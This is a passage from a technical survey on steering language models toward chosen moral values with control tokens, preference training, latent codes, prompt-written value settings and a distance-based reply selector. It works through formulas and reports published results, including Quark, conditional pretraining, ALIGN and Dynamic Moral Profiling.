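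The formula also explains why a token adds unrequested features to the output. The model imitates the whole text that carries the label. If most texts labelled "authority high" are sermons and official notices, the advice about the friend will probably sound like a sermon or an official notice. A developer can reduce this effect by labelling many kinds of text, so that sermons also appear under "low".

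Errors in the labels weaken both tokens. If the judge flips a share ε of the labels at random, a reply's probability of earning "high" changes from p to (1 − 2ε)p + ε. At ε = 0.1, the probabilities for A and B become 0.26 and 0.74, the products become 0.182 and 0.222, and B's share under "high" falls to 55%. Its share under "low" rises from 10% to 13%. At ε = 0.5, the labels contain no information, and both tokens leave B at its base rate of 30%.

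An error rate of 10% is optimistic for values. Kim and colleagues' judges disagreed with people on the sign 13% of the time for ranking and 18% for rating. If labels were flipped at random at those rates, "high" would give B in only 53% or 49% of cases, respectively. Real errors are unlikely to be random, and systematic errors can be worse. If the judge consistently mislabels mentions of the law as respect for authority, the model will learn to mention the law.

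Keskar and colleagues use Bayes' rule to find the sources that a finished text most resembles. They compute the text's probability under each code and rank the codes. The same calculation could check a value token. If a reply that people consider deferential is no more probable under "authority high" than under "authority low", the model has not learned the distinction. But the results can be fragile. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed the top three sources from r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy and r/science to r/eli5, r/science and r/unpopularopinion.

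### Quark: repeating the procedure

A developer can go beyond plain imitation by repeating the procedure on the model's own output. The developer trains on the replies the model gives under "high", labels them again by the same standard, and conditions on "high" once more. In the example, B is four times as likely as A to earn the label, so each round multiplies the odds of B against A by four. The odds rise from 3 to 7 at the start to 12 to 7 after one round, 48 to 7 after two and 192 to 7 after three, giving B a probability of 63%, 87% and 96% after the three rounds respectively.

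Lu and colleagues built their method, Quark, around such rounds. In each one, the model writes replies with the token for the highest reward in front, and a scoring function rates them. The new replies join a pool that still contains the older ones. Quark then sorts the pool by score, cuts it into K equal parts and gives each part its own token, from r₁ for the lowest scores to r_K for the highest. Training draws equally from all K parts and maximises

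log p_θ(y | x, r_k) − β Σₜ KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ)

The first term is next-token prediction with the reward token in the input. The second is a penalty for moving away from the original model p₀, summed over the tokens of the reply. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The penalty keeps the text fluent and makes the odds grow more slowly than in the simple calculation.

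Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large (2019) with five reward tokens to avoid toxic text, using Google's Perspective API to score toxicity. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a test opening was toxic fell from 52% to 3.5%. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, reduced it to 4.4%. The text became slightly less predictable to a larger model, with perplexity rising from 11.3 to 12.5 (PPO reached 14.3). For sentiment, the share of positive continuations after neutral openings rose from 50% to 95%, and after negative openings from 0% to 47%.

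The toxicity figures come from the same API that supplied the training scores, so some of the gain could reflect the API's quirks. People who compared the texts found smaller differences. They rated Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%, and preferred neither in the other 72%.

Quark divides its current pool of replies into fifths by score, so what each token stands for can change during training. As the model improves, the pool fills with better replies, and a reply that was in the top fifth in the first round may later fall in the middle fifth. This is fine for someone who only wants the least toxic text available, but a user who sets authority to medium in a value vector wants a fixed amount of deference, and the middle token would stand for a different amount each round. Fixed cut-offs on the score avoid this, although some levels may then have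 very few examples.

Lu and colleagues also tested only the highest token. The other four helped the model distinguish good text from bad during training, but the experiments don't show whether r₃ produces text of intermediate toxicity.

### "Good" and "bad" tokens from the start of training

Quark changes the behavior of a model that has already been trained. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead included value tokens from the first training step. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens of text. The three tasks were to avoid offensive text, avoid personal data such as phone numbers, and write Python code that follows the PEP8 style guide.

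Korbak and colleagues scored individual sentences, or lines in the case of code, and put a "good" token in front of each one whose reward R reached a threshold t and a "bad" token in front of the rest. For personal data and code style, t was zero and R was minus the number of violations per character, so a single violation made a sentence or line "bad". For toxicity, R was minus the probability of toxicity that their classifier assigned, so it was never positive. Their table of settings gives t as 0.00056 for toxicity, which must therefore refer to the probability itself. Earlier work had put one token in front of a whole document, and they found that labelling each sentence worked much better. In the tax example, a long reply that defends the tax office in one paragraph and mocks it in the next would get a different label for each part instead of one label based on an average.

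A model trained with a token on each sentence learns to predict the tokens as well as the text, so it can write a "bad" token in the middle of a reply and then continue with text that matches it. For toxicity and personal data, Korbak and colleagues set the probability of both the "good" and "bad" tokens to zero during generation. They also left 1% of training sentences without a token, which slightly improved the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

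The method, called conditional training, reduced the average toxicity of generated text to 0.0011, from 0.0141 for the same model with standard training. It was the only one of the five alternatives tested that always gave one of the best trade-offs between avoiding bad content and staying close to GPT-3 (2020), which served as a rough measure of general ability. Another alternative, discarding documents with low scores, also removed a lot of bad content but made the models less capable on two of the three tasks. After further training on standard language tasks, the conditionally trained toxicity model averaged 71.4 points and the standard model 72.1. The loss from conditional training was larger on a test of solving programming problems.

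Discarding documents would be even less suitable for value vectors, because a developer who removes every text that defies authority has no examples left to teach the model "authority low".

Korbak and colleagues also started with models from standard training and added the tokens only for the last half or the last tenth of the data. The score for revealing personal data (lower is better) was 0.0013 with tokens throughout training and 0.0018 with tokens for the last half. The gap was larger when another model searched for prompts that would make the trained model reveal personal data. It needed ten rounds to make the model trained with tokens throughout reveal as much as a model that got them late revealed after one round. The amount revealed was still increasing after ten rounds for every method.

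Few developers can afford to train a large model from scratch just to give it value tokens, so adding them to an existing model matters more in practice. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes how to do this with two tokens. Each token's embedding starts as the average of all the other tokens' embeddings, plus a little random noise. Korbak and colleagues report that performance still dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens of further training.

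### Several scores in one input

A vector needs more than one token. With settings c₁ to cₖ the formula becomes

p(y | x, c₁, …, cₖ) ∝ p(y | x) p(c₁, …, cₖ | x, y)

and the model imitates replies that carry all k labels at once. There may be very few of these. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that many of the newer methods use, has about 64,000 requests with four replies each, or 256,000 replies. Six values with three levels each would leave about 350 replies per vector if they were spread evenly, and six values with seven levels would leave about two. They would not be spread evenly, so users will often request held-out combinations, meaning combinations of levels that never occurred together in training.

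Developers have conditioned chat models on several scores since at least 2023, when Dong and colleagues published SteerLM. Rewards-in-Context, Directional Preference Alignment and Controllable Preference Optimization followed in 2024, and *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) followed in 2025. These methods differ in what they put into the input and in which replies training makes more likely.

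| Method | What enters the input | What the loss rewards | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | The reply's own scores on several attributes | Predicting that reply | Helpfulness, humour, toxicity and similar attributes |
| Rewards-in-Context | The reply's own scores from several reward models | Predicting that reply | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour |
| Directional Preference Alignment | Relative weights for the attributes | Predicting the replies with the highest weighted total | Helpfulness, length |
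| Controllable Preference Optimization | Target levels for some of the attributes | Preferring replies that are near the targets and score high on the other attributes | Helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness |
| Zhang and colleagues | A target score, or five of them | Preferring the reply whose score matches the target | Overall quality, or five aspects of it |

In the earlier example of targets and weights, the reply that urges the person to report the friend scores 0.3 for care and 1.0 for authority, and the reply that suggests a private talk scores 0.5 for care and 0.4 for authority. SteerLM treats the numbers in the input as targets, so its procedure would train the model on both replies, the first with (0.3, 1.0) in the input and the second with (0.5, 0.4). Directional Preference Alignment treats the numbers as weights, so its procedure would train the model on the reply that urges reporting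 if the weights were equal, and on the reply that suggests a talk if all the weight were on care. Rewards-in-Context trains on targets but lets users state weights, which a separate formula converts into target scores when the model is in use.

Controllable Preference Optimization maximises any attribute the user leaves out. This makes more sense for helpfulness than for a moral value, since few people want an unhelpful reply. Suppose the user sets care to 0.5 and doesn't mention authority. The reply that suggests a talk hits the care target and scores 0.4 for authority, while the reply that urges reporting misses the care target by 0.2 but scores 1.0 for authority. If the miss is subtracted from the authority score and both count equally, the totals are 0.4 and 0.8, so training would favour reporting because of a value the user never mentioned.

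### Turning one preference into two

Zhang and colleagues start from a weakness of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same request, one chosen and one rejected. DPO raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, regardless of how good either is. If the chosen reply scores 9 out of 10 and the rejected one scores 8, the model still learns to avoid the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that DPO greatly lowers the probability of good rejected replies.

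Their remedy is to add a target score g to the input and define a new reward

R(x, y, g) = −(g − r(x, y))²

where r is the judge's score. With g = 9, the first reply gets 0 and the second gets −1, so the first is the better one. With g = 8, the order reverses. Every pair in the dataset becomes two pairs, and both replies get a turn as the right answer. This idea suits values better than it suits quality. On the tax question neither reply is bad, and a model that follows value vectors has to keep both available.

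The loss for a pair with target g, better reply w and worse reply l is

−log σ( β log[π(w | x, g) / π₀(w | x, g)] − β log[π(l | x, g) / π₀(l | x, g)] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and σ converts any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when π raises the probability of w by a larger factor than the probability of l.

Training on preferences also allows stronger steering than imitation does. Conditional training multiplies each reply's base probability by p(c | x, y), which depends entirely on the labels. In the objective from which DPO is derived, the factor is exp(r/β), and the developer chooses β. If replies A and B have base probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, the model gives B 44% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 0.1. A lower β also makes the model follow errors in the reward more closely.

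Zhang and colleagues write the target into the model's instructions as an ordinary sentence, "generate responses of score g", instead of using a reserved token, and train the model to follow it. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges replies against those of GPT-4, Qwen2-7B-Instruct (2024) won 20.9% of comparisons after correction for length. Ordinary DPO raised this to 21.5%, and DPO on the doubled dataset raised it to 31.2%. When they used only half the requests, to keep the dataset at its original size, the model still won 29.6%.

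They also varied the target, which neither Lu and colleagues nor Korbak and colleagues did in their main tests. As intended, the win rate fell with the target, from 31.2% at 10 to 28.7% at 8 and 25.6% at 6. But the model with a target of 6 still did better than the original model, so changing the target seems to raise or lower quality without fixing it at a particular level. A more direct test would be to have the judge score the replies and compare those scores with the targets.

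The version with five targets used complexity, instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and depth. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) as the base model, it won 56.6% of comparisons, against 53.7% for SimPO, a strong competitor. These win rates measure overall quality, so they don't show whether a user could turn honesty down without changing helpfulness.

None of the methods described so far used scores for moral foundations or Schwartz's values. CTRL learned sources, styles and star ratings. Quark was tested on toxicity, sentiment and repetition, and Korbak and colleagues studied toxicity, personal data and code style. Of the attributes used, honesty and harmlessness are the closest to moral values, and developers normally want both to be high. Two studies do work with moral values, but neither tests tokens trained on them: Adams and colleagues select from finished replies, and Kim and colleagues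 put example texts in the prompt. The argument for such tokens relies on the Bayes formula, which applies to any label, and on results for attributes that judges can probably recognise more easily than respect for authority.

### Codes without names

All these methods need someone to choose the dimensions and score the texts. In *Latent Preference Coding*, Gong, Guan and colleagues (2025) try to learn the dimensions from preference pairs alone. Their data records only which of two replies was better, and they assume that these choices depend on hidden factors that vary from one request to the next.

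The model keeps a codebook of K codes, each a list of numbers e₁, …, e_K that training adjusts. Two small networks assign weights to the codes. The posterior network receives the request and both replies, with the information which one was preferred, and works out which codes would account for the choice. The prior network receives only the request and has to predict those weights. The weighted sum of the codes,

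z = c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + c_Ke_K,

is then added to the model's internal state just before it computes the probability of each next token. During training, the weights come at first from the posterior network and gradually shift to the prior network. At use, there is no preferred reply to look at, so only the prior network operates.

The training objective comes from a standard argument called variational inference. Write p(w ≻ l | x) for the probability that w is the preferred reply, p(z | x) for the prior network's distribution over codes, and q(z) for the posterior network's. Summing over the codes gives

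log p(w ≻ l | x) = log Σ p(z | x) p(w ≻ l | x, z)

This sum is hard to optimise directly. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(z) turns it into an average under q, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Therefore

log p(w ≻ l | x) ≥ Σ q(z) log p(w ≻ l | x, z) − KL(q ‖ p)

Training raises the right-hand side. Its first term, which takes the same form as the DPO loss, is large when the codes the posterior network picked make the observed preference likely. The KL term penalises the posterior network for picking codes the prior network could not have predicted from the request. Gong and colleagues keep this penalty mild by multiplying it by 0.05.

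Suppose there are two codes, one favouring care and the other authority, and that on the tax question, 60% of annotators prefer the care-first answer. The posterior network gives the care code a weight of 0.9 when the annotator preferred that answer and 0.1 when they didn't. The prior network doesn't distinguish between annotators, and the KL term alone is smallest when it predicts the average, which is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Every user who asks the question then gets about the same mixture. The codes therefore let the model vary its answers by question but not by user. Gong and colleagues leave differences between groups of people to future work.

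The researchers trained Mistral-7B (2023), Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 8B Instruct (both 2024) on UltraFeedback, each with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SimPO. They measured accuracy as how often the model ranked the preferred reply above the other on 1,000 new pairs. Adding the codes raised accuracy in seven of the nine combinations of model and method. With DPO, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 70.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 71.9% to 73.4% for Mistral, but fell from 70.1% to 69.9% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.4 points, so most of these differences are weak evidence on their own. For Llama 3 8B with DPO, accuracy was highest with 32 to 64 codes. One of the largest gains in the study was in school mathematics, where Mistral with IPO went from 30.5% to 42.6%, so the codes capture more than people's values.

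Gong and colleagues ran two further experiments that bear on whether a model needs an explicit input. In one, they decided at random for each pair whether truthfulness or helpfulness determined the better reply. The request contained no sign of which applied, and the codes raised DPO's accuracy by only 1.6 points for truthfulness and 0.5 for helpfulness. In the other, they reversed a share of the preferences and added a marker to the request in every reversed pair. The codes helped at every share tested, and the gain with half of the pairs reversed was larger than in the ordinary setting.

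Gong and colleagues cite the second experiment as evidence that the method withstands noisy labels, but ordinary noise doesn't come with a marker. The marker is effectively a control token, and the experiment suggests that the codes help a model separate conflicting preferences when a marker in the input shows which kind applies. The researchers tested only on unmarked requests with the original preferences, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding the marker would make the model reverse its choice.

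The codes also have no names, so a user can't ask for "authority low." Their numbering is arbitrary, since swapping codes 3 and 17, along with the network outputs that select them, doesn't change the loss. Gong and colleagues plotted the mixtures that the model chose for different requests and found that they clustered by the dataset each request came from. A code could therefore represent a type of task, a style of answer or a blend of several values.

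A developer could try to name the codes afterwards by giving the posterior network pairs of replies that differ in a known value and recording which codes receive the most weight. If code 12 stands out whenever the preferred reply shows more care, "care" is a reasonable name for it, provided that raising its weight also makes new replies more caring. The developer would still need scored texts and would have to repeat the process after every retraining.

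## Writing the vector into the prompt

Unlike learned codes, which come out of training without names, values such as "authority" and "care" have names whose meanings a chat model has already learned from ordinary text. A developer can therefore write the settings into the prompt in words and change them with every request, without retraining the model. In 2023, Kang and colleagues were still fine-tuning a model to give it a chosen distribution of Schwartz values, which requires more training for each new profile.

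In the example of the friend who evades tax, the developer could write "authority high, care low" in several ways:

- Name the value: "Give a reply that aligns with the value 'authority'."
- Define each value and describe its level: "Authority means respect for established rules. Treat the duty to obey tax law as binding, even if the friend suffers for it."
- State a strength: "You value authority strongly and care slightly."
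- Give numbers: "Authority: 0.8. Care: 0.2."

The shorter forms leave more for the model to interpret. A value's name alone doesn't specify a level, and nobody knows in advance how much care a model will express when the prompt says "slightly" or 0.2. Descriptions are more explicit, but someone has to write them. Six values with seven levels each need 42 descriptions, which is manageable as long as the model can combine the descriptions it receives together.

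Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) tested the shortest form, naming one Schwartz value in the prompt, in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*. They asked Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored (2023), a model without the usual moral guardrails, to continue 1,000 everyday dialogues with a short response that aligned with the named value. A classifier found the requested value in 82% of cases on average, against 55% when the prompt asked only for a short response. Their own score, which runs from 0 to 1 and also penalises losing a value that the dialogue already expressed, rose from 0.57 to 0.83.

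The effect differed greatly between values. The share rose from 37% to 84% for self-direction but only from 41% to 51% for conformity. These differences are hard to trust because the classifier is unreliable. When it labeled test sentences as supporting a value, opposing it or neutral, it was right only 52% of the time for self-direction. It also received the last line of the dialogue along with the new reply, so it may have attributed another speaker's values to the model.

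### Six attributes in medical triage

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, used the longer form, with a description of each level, for medical triage, where experts often disagree about whom to treat first. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios, each testing one of six "decision-maker attributes", and labelled the choices as high or low on that attribute. In one scenario, an ambulance worker has just loaded a patient when the police identify the patient as an armed robber who shot a shop clerk. The clerk is in equally serious condition, and the ambulance has room for one. Taking the robber counts as high on continuing care, and unloading him to take the clerk counts as low.

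Each attribute has one prompt for high and one for low:

| Attribute (scenarios) | High prompt | Low prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus (3) | Follow the rules even where the case seems to call for an exception | Make exceptions where a rule doesn't fit the case or leads to a worse result |
| Fairness (6) | Give everyone's needs equal weight, whatever their group, status or past actions | Favour friends, one's own group, people of high status, and patients injured while virtuous or innocent |
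| Risk aversion (8) | Prefer options with a narrow range of outcomes | Take risks for a better outcome |
| Continuing care (12) | Stay with current patients, even if switching might help more people | Switch to new patients if this could improve outcomes overall |
| Moral desert (12) | Favour patients hurt while helping others or through no fault of their own | Ignore moral merit and go by urgency or other factors |
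| Utilitarianism (21) | Seek the greatest good for the greatest number, even if this harms some | Go by feelings towards patients, or by values such as kindness and loyalty |

The meaning of "low" varies by row. For moral desert, it means indifference, so the model should stop considering who deserves treatment, while for fairness it means opposition, and the prompt calls for reasoning that reflects the model's "prejudices". Unlike a bare 0, a level written out in words shows which meaning applies.

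The descriptions also overlap. Those for low fairness and high moral desert both include favouring patients who were injured while virtuous or innocent. If fairness and moral desert were both set high, the prompt would contain instructions to ignore patients' past actions and to reward them. Hu and colleagues avoided this conflict by setting one attribute at a time.

### Subtracting the answers to the opposite prompt

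Hu and colleagues measured how often a model picked the choice that matched the requested level. They also tried a way of removing the model's own leanings. They sampled five answers with the prompt for the requested level and five with the prompt for the opposite level, then subtracted the second set of votes from the first:

score(a) = number of answers a under the requested prompt − number of answers a under the opposite prompt

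Suppose the request is for low continuing care, and the model leans towards keeping the patient it already has. It chooses the robber three times and the clerk twice under the low prompt, and the robber all five times under the high prompt. A majority vote under the low prompt would select the robber. After subtraction, the robber has 3 − 5 = −2 and the clerk has 2 − 0 = 2, so the method selects the clerk. The subtraction picks the answer that is more common under the low prompt than under the high prompt, even if the model chooses it less often than the other answer under both.

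The table shows accuracy for high and low targets, in percent. All four models date from 2023.

| Model | No attribute in the prompt | Requested prompt only | Opposite prompt subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 60.6 / 39.4 | 58.3 / 38.6 | 46.5 / 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5 / 45.5 | 73.0 / 64.2 | 80.5 / 84.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.9 / 45.1 | 68.9 / 54.8 | 75.0 / 75.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4 / 50.6 | 79.6 / 76.1 | 83.0 / 86.4 |

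Falcon did not follow the prompts, but the other three models did. For Mistral and Llama 2 7B, the prompt alone worked better for high targets than for low ones, and the subtraction removed this gap.

The improvement comes from the opposite prompt, not the extra samples. With Llama 2 13B, five answers under the requested prompt gave an accuracy of 79.5% for high targets and 75.8% for low ones, about the same as a single answer. Adding five answers under the opposite prompt raised these to 83.0% and 86.4%. With only one answer of each kind, accuracy for high targets fell to 66.3%.

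Subtraction is poorly suited to value vectors with more than two levels because it can't produce a medium setting. It turns any difference between the two sets of votes into a firm choice, whether the prompts moved one vote or five, and "medium" has no opposite to subtract. If the prompts have no effect, small random differences determine the answer.

### What ALIGN changed

Members of the same research group later built a more general system and tested it on the same triage scenarios in *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025). The system constrains the model's output to a fixed format, with a reason before the choice, so the chosen option is always unambiguous. Users can swap the model, the dataset or the attribute and compare two versions side by side. In one such comparison, a car has hit both a thief and the person who tried to stop him. Mistral 7B treats the thief first because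 his injuries are worse. With moral desert set high, it treats the other person first and cites that person's "moral merit".

ALIGN's experiments use the model's most probable answer instead of sampling several, and they leave out the opposite prompt. They also include Kaleido, a model trained to judge whether a statement supports or opposes a given value. Kaleido rates each option for the attribute without being told what to choose, and the program uses these ratings to pick one.

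The accuracies below are in percent. The four prompted models are all from 2024. A model that ignores the prompt is right for one of the two targets and wrong for the other, so it scores 50%.

| Attribute | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Kaleido-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | 83.3 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Fairness | 75.0 | 58.3 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 50.0 |
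| Risk aversion | 56.3 | 50.0 | 87.5 | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| Continuing care | 87.5 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| Moral desert | 83.3 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 87.5 |
| Utilitarianism | 64.3 | 69.0 | 64.3 | 73.8 | 83.3 |
| Mean | 75.0 | 65.7 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 82.6 |

The hardest attribute varies by model. Risk aversion was the weakest for Mistral 7B and the strongest for Qwen, while fairness was the weakest for Kaleido and tied for the strongest for Llama 3.3 70B. Hu and colleagues name utilitarianism and risk aversion as the hardest in their main text, but fairness in their appendix. The dataset is too small for a reliable ranking. Protocol focus has three scenarios with two targets each, so a single changed answer moves its accuracy by 17 points.

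The results also weaken the idea that bigger models follow such prompts better. Hu and colleagues saw this pattern in the two Llama 2 models, and Llama 3.3 70B beats Llama 3.1 8B here. But Mistral 7B does as well as Llama 3.3 70B, and Llama 2 13B averaged 78% in the 2024 study with the requested prompt alone. Kaleido, which never had to act on an instruction, did best on average. This suggests that models can recognise a value in an option more easily than they can choose according to it.

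### Sixty values as a list of scores

Six written descriptions are practical, but sixty would make a very long prompt. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) give the model numbers instead, using a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. Unlike most value vectors, the method aims to reproduce the spread of opinion among people who judge the same dilemma, and it uses many vectors to do so.

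Their data come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and others tell them whether they were in the wrong. The dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, about 32 per dilemma, each with a written reason. Russo and colleagues took the dimensions from these reasons and from models' reasons for their own verdicts, instead of from a psychological theory:

1. Kaleido extracted the values from every reason, which produced 3,783 different expressions, many of them as specific as "emotional well-being of your brother".
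2. A second program turned each expression into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped similar expressions into 73 clusters.
3. GPT-4o-mini (2024) named the clusters, removed duplicates and moved expressions that were in the wrong place.
4. Five people reviewed the result, and four of them arrived at the same 60 values.

The human review mattered because the automatic clusters were poor. Their silhouette score, which approaches 1 when clusters are well separated and 0 when they overlap, was only 0.09. The final list still contains near-duplicates, such as "welfare" and "well-being" or "punctuality" and "respect for time". The list printed in the paper's 2025 version has 59 names and omits honesty, although honesty is among the ten values people mentioned most.

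The next step is to find out which values matter for which topic. Let G₀(v) be the share of all human reasons that mention value v. For each topic t, Russo and colleagues fit a distribution

Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(αG₀), with α = 10

A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. Here it keeps the shares for a topic close to the overall shares unless the topic's own data point elsewhere. The standard formula for the expected share of value v, when the topic has n mentions of values and nᵥ of them are of v, is

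(αG₀(v) + nᵥ) / (α + n)

Suppose α is 10 and loyalty makes up 2% of mentions overall. If a topic has 10 mentions and three are of loyalty, the formula gives (0.2 + 3)/20 = 16%, well below the raw 30%. If it has 200 mentions and 60 are of loyalty, the formula gives 60.2/210 = 29%. An α this small therefore has a large effect only on topics with little data.

For each human judgment of a dilemma, the method then draws one profile from the topic's distribution. Russo and colleagues keep about three values per profile and scale them to add up to 1, so a profile might be loyalty 0.5, family 0.3 and honesty 0.2. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) printed the prompt in the first version of the paper. It describes a profile of 60 values with scores from 0 (no relevance) to 1 (utmost importance) and instructs the model to judge entirely by this profile and give a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable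 with a reason.

The prompt describes these scores as how much each value counts, so they are weights. But the scaling doesn't match that description, because if three values are equally and supremely important to someone, each gets 0.33, which is fairly low on the prompt's scale. This doesn't matter if the model uses only the ratios between the scores, but none of the experiments test whether it does.

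### The 64.3% gain

Russo and colleagues compare the share of people who found an action acceptable with the share of model replies that rated it acceptable. If the shares are 60% and 90%, the gap is 30 points. Their strongest baseline was a "council" that pooled replies from ten models released between 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its average gap was 22 points. With the profiles, the average gap fell to 8 points, which they report as a 64.3% improvement.

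The 2026 version keeps this figure and adds a fairer test. The first test built the profiles from human reasons about the same dilemmas it used to evaluate them. On 300 new dilemmas, the gap fell from 24 to 11 points, a 54.2% reduction. The profiles therefore also help on new dilemmas, though somewhat less than in the first test.

The largest reported gain was on the dilemmas with the most disagreement, where the gap fell from 31 to 5 points. On these, 50% to 60% of people took the majority's side, so a program that split its verdicts evenly without reading the dilemmas would miss by 0 to 10 points, or about 5 on average. Random variety among the profiles could therefore produce much the same result. But it can't explain the overall figure, because an even split would miss by about 25 points across all the dilemmas.

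Profiles made from the six moral foundations did not improve on the baselines. Russo and colleagues conclude that the 60 values are more useful because they are more specific. The 60 values may also help because they allow more varied profiles. There are 34,220 ways to pick three values from 60, but only 20 ways to pick three foundations from six.

The profiles also widened the range of reasons that models gave. Ten values accounted for 81.6% of all the values in the models' reasons without profiles, and 51.3% with them. In people's reasons, the ten most common values made up 35.2%. Russo and colleagues also merged several profiles into a single answer that presents different views. A hundred people compared such answers with ordinary ones and preferred them in 51.6% of comparisons, a very small advantage.

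The main result is only indirect evidence that a value vector can guide the advice one person receives. It is based on totals over about 32 replies, with no check of whether a particular reply followed its own profile. The replies could match the human split even if the model regularly misread the scores for loyalty.

### Scoring the replies and measuring the distance

As in ALIGN's use of Kaleido, Adams and colleagues have the model score the candidate replies without giving it the vector, and a distance rule then picks the reply whose scores are closest to the vector.

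For each value, the model receives a definition, the question, all the candidate replies together and five scored examples. The examples are chosen for their similarity to the question and so that every level of the value appears at least once. For each reply, the model writes a sentence of reasoning and then a score from 0 to 100. The program repeats this five times, averages each reply's scores and divides the average by 100. If the five authority scores for a reply are 30, 40, 40, 40 and 50, the reply gets 0.4.

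Suppose there are three replies to the tax question, with these scores:

| Reply | Care | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the friend now | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Suggest a private talk | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Keep quiet | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

For a user whose vector is care 0.67, loyalty 0.67 and authority 0.33, the distance to the private talk is

√(0.17² + 0.03² + 0.07²) = 0.19

The next table gives the distances for this user and two others, with the vector in the order care, loyalty, authority.

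| Vector | Report | Private talk | Keep quiet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.47 | Private talk |
| (0.33, 0.17, 0.83) | 0.19 | 0.70 | 1.20 | Report |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.52 | 0.71 | 0.40 | Keep quiet |

The model scored the replies once, and the same nine scores are used for all three users. If the prompt contained the vector, the model would have to answer the question again for each user.

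Users can also inspect the scores behind a choice. A user who objects to the advice to keep quiet can look up why that reply got 0.6 for care and correct the score if the reasoning is wrong. A large distance can indicate that none of the candidates fits. With all three settings at 1, for example, the nearest reply is the private talk, at a distance of 0.84. The rule as Adams and colleagues use it would still pick that reply, but a developer could set a limit beyond which the system requests more candidates.

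### How accurate the two approaches are

Adams and colleagues compared the distance rule with a prompt that describes the vector in words, such as an instruction to select the reply that "strongly demonstrates care". They used the moral benchmark, whose seven levels come from three annotators' votes, and HelpSteer2, which contains pairs of replies to ordinary requests, each rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An answer counts as correct if it is the reply whose human labels are nearest to the vector.

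The percentages below are averages over 60 sampled vectors for the moral benchmark and 50 for HelpSteer2. Both models date from 2024.

| Benchmark | Model | Vector in the prompt | Distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Moral | Llama 3.3 70B | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 68.4 |

A random choice would be right 50% of the time on HelpSteer2, where each request has two replies, and at most 50% of the time on the moral benchmark, where each question has at least two. The distance rule is better in every row, but on moral questions it scores only about nine points above chance, while the prompt scores about five points above.

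Using a model more than twenty times as large barely helped on the moral benchmark, although it raised the distance rule's accuracy by 9.4 points on HelpSteer2. If the main problem were the small model's ability, the larger one should have done better on both. The moral labels are a more likely cause, because they depend on which rules the annotators happened to think of, and even a perfect judge of care would often disagree with them.

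The examples in the prompt don't explain the distance rule's advantage, because when Adams and colleagues also gave examples to the model that chose directly, its accuracy stayed about the same or fell. On the moral benchmark with Llama 3.2 3B, sampling five answers and taking the majority raised the prompt's accuracy from 50.1% to 55.1%, a larger gain than switching from the prompt to the distance rule gave.

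Accuracy falls for both the prompt and the distance rule as the vector gets longer. With all five HelpSteer2 attributes in the vector, the prompt did no better than chance. On the moral benchmark, it did much worse with six values than with one. The distance rule stayed above chance at every length. Kaleido, which did best on the triage scenarios, was only slightly better than chance for vectors of any length. The triage options clearly differ on one attribute, which probably made Kaleido's task much easier than rating chatbots' replies to forum questions.

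### The pull towards "high"

The models that Adams and colleagues tested tended to choose replies that score high on every value, even when the prompt didn't mention any. Reward models, trained to predict which replies people prefer, showed the same tendency more strongly, especially on HelpSteer2. Putting the vector in the prompt only partly overcame this tendency, and did notably worse when all the settings were low than when all were high. The distance rule was about equally accurate in both cases.

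Training explains this difference fairly well. Developers train chat models to give caring, fair and helpful replies, so an instruction to select a reply that demonstrates harm works against that training. Scoring such a reply 10 out of 100 for care doesn't, because the model only has to recognise the harm. A program does the selecting, and it has no trained preference for caring replies. Hu and colleagues' subtraction handles this preference differently, by cancelling it out when it affects both prompts equally.

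Developers may have reason not to want this. Under Adams and colleagues' definitions, a user who sets care to 0 gets the most harmful reply available, and the tendency towards "high" would have given them some protection.

### What the distance rule requires

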